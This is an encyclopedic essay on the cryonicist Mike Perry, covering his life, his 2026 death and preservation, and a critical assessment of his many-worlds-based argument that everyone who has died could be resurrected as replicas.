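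Pizer had long wanted to give poorer cryonicists somewhere to live near a storage facility as they aged. In January 1995 the Venturists bought a house in Phoenix, which they called Ventureville, and Perry announced in their newsletter that Pizer had "finally succeeded." A few people rented rooms for about a year, and the house was sold after they left. Pizer later built a resort near Mayer that he hoped would grow into a cryonics community, but he sold that too. In the 2021 article, Perry quoted his hopeful announcement and described what became of the project.

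The Society for Universal Immortalism, which Perry cofounded and served as president, had the much larger hope that science would eventually resurrect everyone who had ever lived. The staff biographies describe this aim but none of the society's activities, so it is hard to tell how much it did to pursue it. Perry also took the idea to other groups. *In Memory of Mike Perry* (Cannon, 2026) lists his memberships in the Christian Transhumanist Association, Terasem and the Church of Perpetual Life. He also advised the Mormon Transhumanist Association, which Lincoln Cannon helped to found, and spoke at its conferences.

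### Death and preservation

Perry spent the weekend before his death at the Mormon Transhumanist Association's twentieth-anniversary retreat, where he played one of his digital music compositions. He told Cannon that he planned to retire from his paid job at Alcor but keep working there for free. On the evening of April 14, 2026, a vehicle struck him while he was on foot. He died in intensive care the next morning, at 78, with Alcor's response team standing by. The team took him to Scottsdale for neuropreservation. The association called the result "an excellent cryopreservation" but gave no supporting measurements or scans.

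## How did he argue that everyone who has died could be brought back?

Perry thought people in the far future could bring back the dead by making replicas of them, even if they had to guess much of what those people had been like. In *Forever for All* (Perry, 2000), he tried to bring together two groups that hoped to defeat death through science but had mostly worked separately. One was physicists who speculated that an immensely advanced civilization might one day resurrect everyone, and the other was cryonicists, who wanted to survive personally through nearer-term methods. According to the book's web page, Perry was later preparing a revised version.

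The argument has five steps:

1. No supernatural help will come. If anyone raises the dead, it will be people or their successors, working within the laws of physics.
2. A person is a pattern of mental activity. A brain runs the pattern now, but another medium could run it too.
3. All possible finite histories are real, in this universe or in others. Perry called this Unboundedness, and his main support for it was Hugh Everett's many-worlds theory.
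4. Like objects share identity, so two bodies or machines that produce exactly the same conscious experience are one person. He called this Interchangeability.
5. A suitable replica made in the far future is therefore the person who died, even if its makers guessed part of the pattern.

If someone had left a complete record of their brain, the second and fourth steps would be enough to bring them back. Nearly everyone who has died left no such record, so Perry needed Unboundedness to cover them.

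### A person as a pattern

The second step relies on functionalism, the theory that a mental state is defined by what it does, not what it is made of. On this view, a person is like a program, and the brain is like the computer running it. Perry pointed out that the body constantly replaces its own matter. Someone who woke after many years in a coma would be made almost entirely of new matter, yet nobody would call them a new person. He then imagined a technology that took a preserved person apart and rebuilt them, first from the original components and then from similar ones. He thought the same person would wake up in either case.

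Uploading, the transfer of a personality to a computer, fits easily into this theory. Perry thought it might free people from nearly all the limits of the body, but he described it as only a possibility. A large enough computer could in principle simulate any finite physical system, including a brain, but this shows at most that a computer could reproduce what a brain does. Whether the result would be conscious depends on whether functionalism is true, which philosophers still dispute.

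Perry also had to say what links a person to their earlier self. He borrowed a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined technicians turning him, by tiny steps, into an exact copy of Greta Garbo. The woman at the end has Garbo's memories and none of Parfit's. Perry concluded that she is not Parfit, so an unbroken chain of small changes does not guarantee survival. In his view, survival depends on how closely the later person's memories and character connect with the earlier one's.

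He went on to claim that survival does not require continuity. By his account, a copy that came about by pure luck, with no causal link to the dead person, would still be that person. The Garbo case does not support this claim, because it shows that continuity is not enough for survival but not whether it is necessary. Max More, Perry's colleague in cryonics, was among those who thought continuity was necessary.

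### All possible histories

Unboundedness is the claim that "in the whole of existence, all possible, finite histories actually happen." Perry called a history possible if quantum mechanics gives it a probability above zero. This includes a history in which Napoleon won at Waterloo, but not one in which he drew a round square.

The visible universe is far too small to contain every history. Perry considered a black-and-white picture of 1,024 by 1,024 dots, with 256 possible shades for each dot. One picture takes 8,388,608 bits, so the number of different pictures is 2 to the power of 8,388,608, which has about 2.5 million digits. By the estimate Perry used, the visible universe can hold about 10¹²² bits, a number with only 123 digits, so it could not hold even one bit for each picture.

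Everett's many-worlds theory, published in 1957, would supply the extra room. In the older Copenhagen interpretation of quantum mechanics, a measurement makes an object settle at random into one of its possible states. In many-worlds, every outcome happens and the observer splits too. When a photon meets a half-silvered mirror, one version of the observer sees it bounce off and another sees it pass through. Perry liked the theory because it needs neither true randomness nor influences that travel faster than light.

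He also found tentative support in an experiment on photons that can take either of two paths. The photons build up a pattern of bands as long as nothing marks which path each one took. If the experimenters tag the photons by path, the bands disappear, but if they erase the tag in flight, the bands return. Perry explained this as worlds splitting when the photons are tagged and rejoining when the tag is erased. However, the standard equations predict the same result under both the many-worlds and Copenhagen interpretations, and Perry conceded that a supporter of the Copenhagen view could say no true observation had taken place.

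Another of his arguments began with the fact that a proton is about 1,836 times as heavy as an electron. Chemistry as we know it depends on this difference, which nobody has fully explained. If there are many universes with different kinds of particles, it is less surprising that one of them suits life. That would be a reason to believe in many universes, but not in every possible history.

Perry rated many-worlds as roughly a toss-up. If it was false, he thought Unboundedness was still about a toss-up. Taken literally, those odds give

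1/2 + (1/2 × 1/2) = 3/4.

Perry claimed only "a good, fighting chance" and admitted that he had little basis for any estimate. The two probabilities of one-half reflect ignorance, so the resulting three-quarters probability should not reassure anyone much.

### When are two people one?

Interchangeability has some odd results. Suppose two exact duplicates of a woman, in identical rooms, are each told that one of them is wearing a red hat and the other a blue one. In Perry's view, they remain one person until they find out which hat they have on, when they become two.

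The same reasoning applies to ignorance about other people. Suppose Ann does not know whether Bob ever owned a dog. If all histories are real, exact copies of Ann exist both in histories where he did and in histories where he didn't. Perry held that these copies are all one Ann, and that both histories are therefore real for her. When Bob tells her the answer, she splits into an Ann who learns that he did and an Ann who learns that he didn't.

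Perry called Interchangeability a point of view and did not think anyone could test it. He compared it with the gloomy idea that a new person wakes up in your bed each morning, which also fits the facts but which hardly anybody accepts. Since the facts allowed several definitions of survival, he chose one that made resurrection possible. Otherwise, he wrote, he would have to admit that the world contained "major, unrightable wrongs."

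He was candid about this, but it is the weakest part of the argument. Someone afraid of dying usually wants to know whether they will have any more experiences. If that question has a factual answer, choosing a more hopeful definition will not change it. Perry believed it has none, but then a person who prefers a stricter definition has made no mistake, and he cannot show them that the replica is the person who died.

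### Parallel recreation

Nikolai Fedorov, a nineteenth-century Moscow librarian and philosopher, hoped to recover the dead exactly. Astronomers can calculate the dates of ancient eclipses from the present motions of the planets, and Fedorov thought people might one day work out in the same way where each atom had been and put it back. The modern form of this proposal, quantum archaeology, would compute past physical states from present evidence. Perry thought quantum uncertainty made it implausible. He was equally skeptical of the hope that we live in a simulation whose programmer has saved all the data.

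In *An Alternative to Quantum Archaeology in Resurrecting the Dead*, Perry (2013) proposed "parallel recreation". Future resurrectors would collect every surviving record and fill the gaps with informed guesses consistent with those records. They would recreate whole populations together so that people's memories of one another agreed. Perry estimated that an object the size of a nine-mile-wide asteroid could store the information for everyone who had ever lived. He particularly wanted to bring back his parents, and showed the audience their wedding picture from 1946.

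Suppose an 1850 census lists Mary Hall, a seamstress aged 34, born in Ohio, and nothing else about her survives. One recreation of her might remember a brother who drowned, another might remember being an only child, and a third might remember two sisters she disliked. All three would fit the census, provided the resurrectors also recreated relatives to match. If just 100 independent yes-or-no facts about her life were unknown, there would be 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible Marys.

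Perry argued that each of these Marys did live, in some history that led to the same census entry. Since nothing in our present distinguishes those histories, he counted all of them as our past, so a recreated Mary would have true memories. This was his answer to an objection most people would make, that at most one of these is the real Mary and the resurrectors will almost certainly miss her. He raised the problem himself in 2000, when he wrote that most guessed people would seem to be "unhistorical fantasies."

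Perry provisionally named a later version of the theory "minibodies." In this version, some information really is lost, which makes the past ambiguous. Resurrecting the people of one timeline would bring back authentic people who "really did feed into our present," although other timelines had fed into it too. Before he used that name, Perry had already written in *Forever for All* that loss of information makes the past ambiguous, drawing on the experiment with the erased photon tags.

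That experiment is a poor guide to Mary's case. The experimenters removed the tag so thoroughly that no trace of the photon's path remained. A human life leaves traces in scattered light and heat, even if nobody could ever collect and read them, so losing Mary's letters doesn't erase her past from the physical world. Perry has to rely here on Interchangeability and on the claim that anything people in the present cannot know is unsettled for them.

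Even if that claim is right, the Mary who lost a brother and the Mary who never had one are different people by Perry's own standard, so recreating one leaves the other dead. Perry's answer is probably in a demonstration that he ran out of time to give in 2013. Someone tosses a coin, destroys the result before anyone sees it, and tosses again. Nobody can tell whether the second toss matches the first, but both heads and tails come up somewhere in the multiverse. Similarly, resurrectors in other universes would make other guesses and recreate other Marys. Everyone would then return somewhere, though not necessarily to the people who were trying to bring them back.

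Perry's proposal involved guesswork, which some accounts of his views leave out. He told an audience that "you just have to put up with some loss of information." The biography that the Mormon Transhumanist Association prints beside both of his talks instead credits him with the idea that a superintelligence could use "information-recovery techniques" to resurrect everyone. Perry did expect the resurrectors to be far more capable than present-day humans, and he hoped that some of today's immortalists would be among them. He would have been glad if quantum archaeology worked, but he designed parallel recreation for the case in which it didn't.

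### Is the replica really the person who died?

If the resurrectors make two Marys from the same description, the copies cannot both be the original Mary, because they would then be one person, and they are two. Parfit used cases like this to argue that what matters in survival is psychological connection rather than identity, and Mary can have that connection with both copies. Either copy alone would have counted as her survival, so it would be strange to say that making both amounts to her death.

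Perry reached a similar result but still described it in terms of identity. The two Marys are one person as long as their experiences match exactly. After that they are separate people, and each is a "continuer" of the original, his word for a more developed version of an earlier self. A person can have several continuers, so there is no contradiction. The drawback is that before her death, Mary could not have expected a single answer to the question of which one she would be.

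Parfit's view gives Perry less support when the resurrectors have to guess. Parfit allowed the psychological connection to have any cause, however unusual, but nothing in the original Mary's life causes a recreated Mary's memory of a drowned brother. The resurrectors made the memory up. It happens to match a life that someone lived in one of the possible histories, and Perry had to claim that this match is enough.

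The philosopher Antony Flew objected that punishing a replica for the original's crimes would be as unfair as punishing one identical twin for what the other did. Perry replied that twins are not nearly alike enough to count as replicas, and that courts do try people for crimes committed decades earlier, even though their bodies have since replaced most of their matter. But those defendants have a continuous history going back to the crime, so Perry's reply works against someone who thinks identity depends on keeping the same atoms, but not against someone who thinks it depends on that history.

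Cryonicists also disagreed about whether a copy of a person would be the same person. Robert Ettinger, whose book had launched the movement, doubted that a copy or a computer simulation would be. Perry discussed Ettinger's view of identity in "The Self Persistent," a chapter of *The Prospect of Immortality Fifty Years Later*. Cryonicists can avoid much of the problem because a repaired brain would still be the original brain, but Perry also wanted to bring back people whose brains had decayed centuries ago.

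### Why do anything, if everyone will return?

If every possible history happens, Mary returns in some of them whatever anyone does now. Effort still matters in Perry's theory because some histories have more weight than others. He pictured the splitting of worlds as cutting something into slices, with thicker slices for more probable outcomes. The atoms in a graveyard could come together by chance as a living person, but he thought that slice would be too thin to deserve much consideration. He expected resurrection to come from deliberate work, which in this picture helps make the slice for a good outcome thicker.

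This reply requires a way to compare the slices. Many-worlds provides one, since quantum mechanics gives each outcome a probability. If Unboundedness holds only because space is infinite, every history happens infinitely often, and it is much harder to say that one has a larger share than another. Perry acknowledged that the picture was less clear without many-worlds.

He gave more attention to why anyone should bother with cryonics. He imagined an overweight gourmand who hears that aging may soon be curable but also expects everyone to be resurrected, and asked why the man should diet. Another of his characters, Hank, enjoys simple pleasures and does not care whether his memories come from a preserved brain or from guesswork.

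Perry answered that preservation would probably bring people back sooner and with fewer gaps to fill, and that they would keep more of their ties to the world they had known. He predicted that Hank would be content at first, then come to wish he had been preserved. He conjectured that guessed memories would "seem less real" even though they were authentic. In the 2013 talk he added that people who returned early could help resurrect everyone else, and said it was "better to be a benefactor than just a beneficiary."

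This position is consistent, since a real link to one's past can be worth having even if survival does not depend on it. But it makes cryonics a way to get a better return to life, not the only chance of one. Perry did not always keep to that view. He also argued that withholding cryonics would be wrong because it might save a life, yet by his own theory nobody's death is permanent. The benefactor argument avoids this problem, but it will appeal mostly to people who already want to take part in the project. If the theory is wrong, cryonics may be the only chance of returning, which is perhaps the best reason for someone who half believes Perry to sign up.

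### Universal immortalism

Perry believed that people ought to carry out this resurrection and that it should include everyone. He named his system Yuai, partly after universal immortalism and partly from Japanese syllables that he translated as "friendship" and "love." It covered every sentient being, including "the cats and the dogs and the fleas that bite them," as he said in his later talk, though he left the details to others.

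He argued that self-interest and brotherly love would coincide over an eternity, because people who live forever have to keep living with one another and each can gain from what the others become. He thought that resurrected people would enrich the lives of those who brought them back. Repeated dealings give selfish people a reason to cooperate, but mainly with those who can help or harm them. An immortal would seem to gain little from reviving a flea, so Perry needed love as a separate motive for reviving such beings.

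Perry thought that evildoers would return too, and that the resurrectors would cure them. He regarded a tendency to evil as a treatable ailment, not as part of who someone is. But elsewhere in the book he allowed that a person's values might matter more to identity than particular memories do. If so, a tyrant cured of cruelty may no longer be the same person. Perry gave a similar answer about people who did not want to live. He thought the resurrectors could probably find a continuer of the same person who did want to live. He saw this as a way to save them, though it comes close to overriding their wishes.

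In the later talk he called his outlook "Christian atheist universal immortalism." Christian atheists keep the ethics of Jesus without believing in a personal God or the supernatural. Perry found this position attractive but "deathist," because most Christian atheists accept that death is final. He regarded Jesus as a human being and took his instruction to raise the dead as a task for technology. Cannon remembered Perry saying that Christians should take Jesus "more seriously" on this point.

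Perry took much of his moral argument from Fedorov, who taught that children should resurrect their parents, and those parents their own, until everyone was alive again. Fedorov called this the common task of humanity. He was a devout Christian who believed God wanted people to do the work themselves. Perry kept the duty but left out God, and he replaced Fedorov's tracing of atoms with replicas and guesswork. He also proposed cryonics as a common task for the present.

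Perry's debt to the physicist Frank Tipler was more technical. Tipler had argued in *The Physics of Immortality* that beings in the far future would resurrect everyone as part of what he called the Omega Point. Perry took from him the use of many-worlds and much of the case for treating a replica as the original. But Tipler's theory required the universe to end in a particular kind of collapse, and astronomers reported in 1998 that its expansion was speeding up. Perry wanted a theory that could survive such discoveries. Asked after his later talk how the two compared, he said that Tipler was tied to one physical theory and had never shown any interest in cryonics. Perry's version is harder to refute, but partly because it makes fewer testable predictions.
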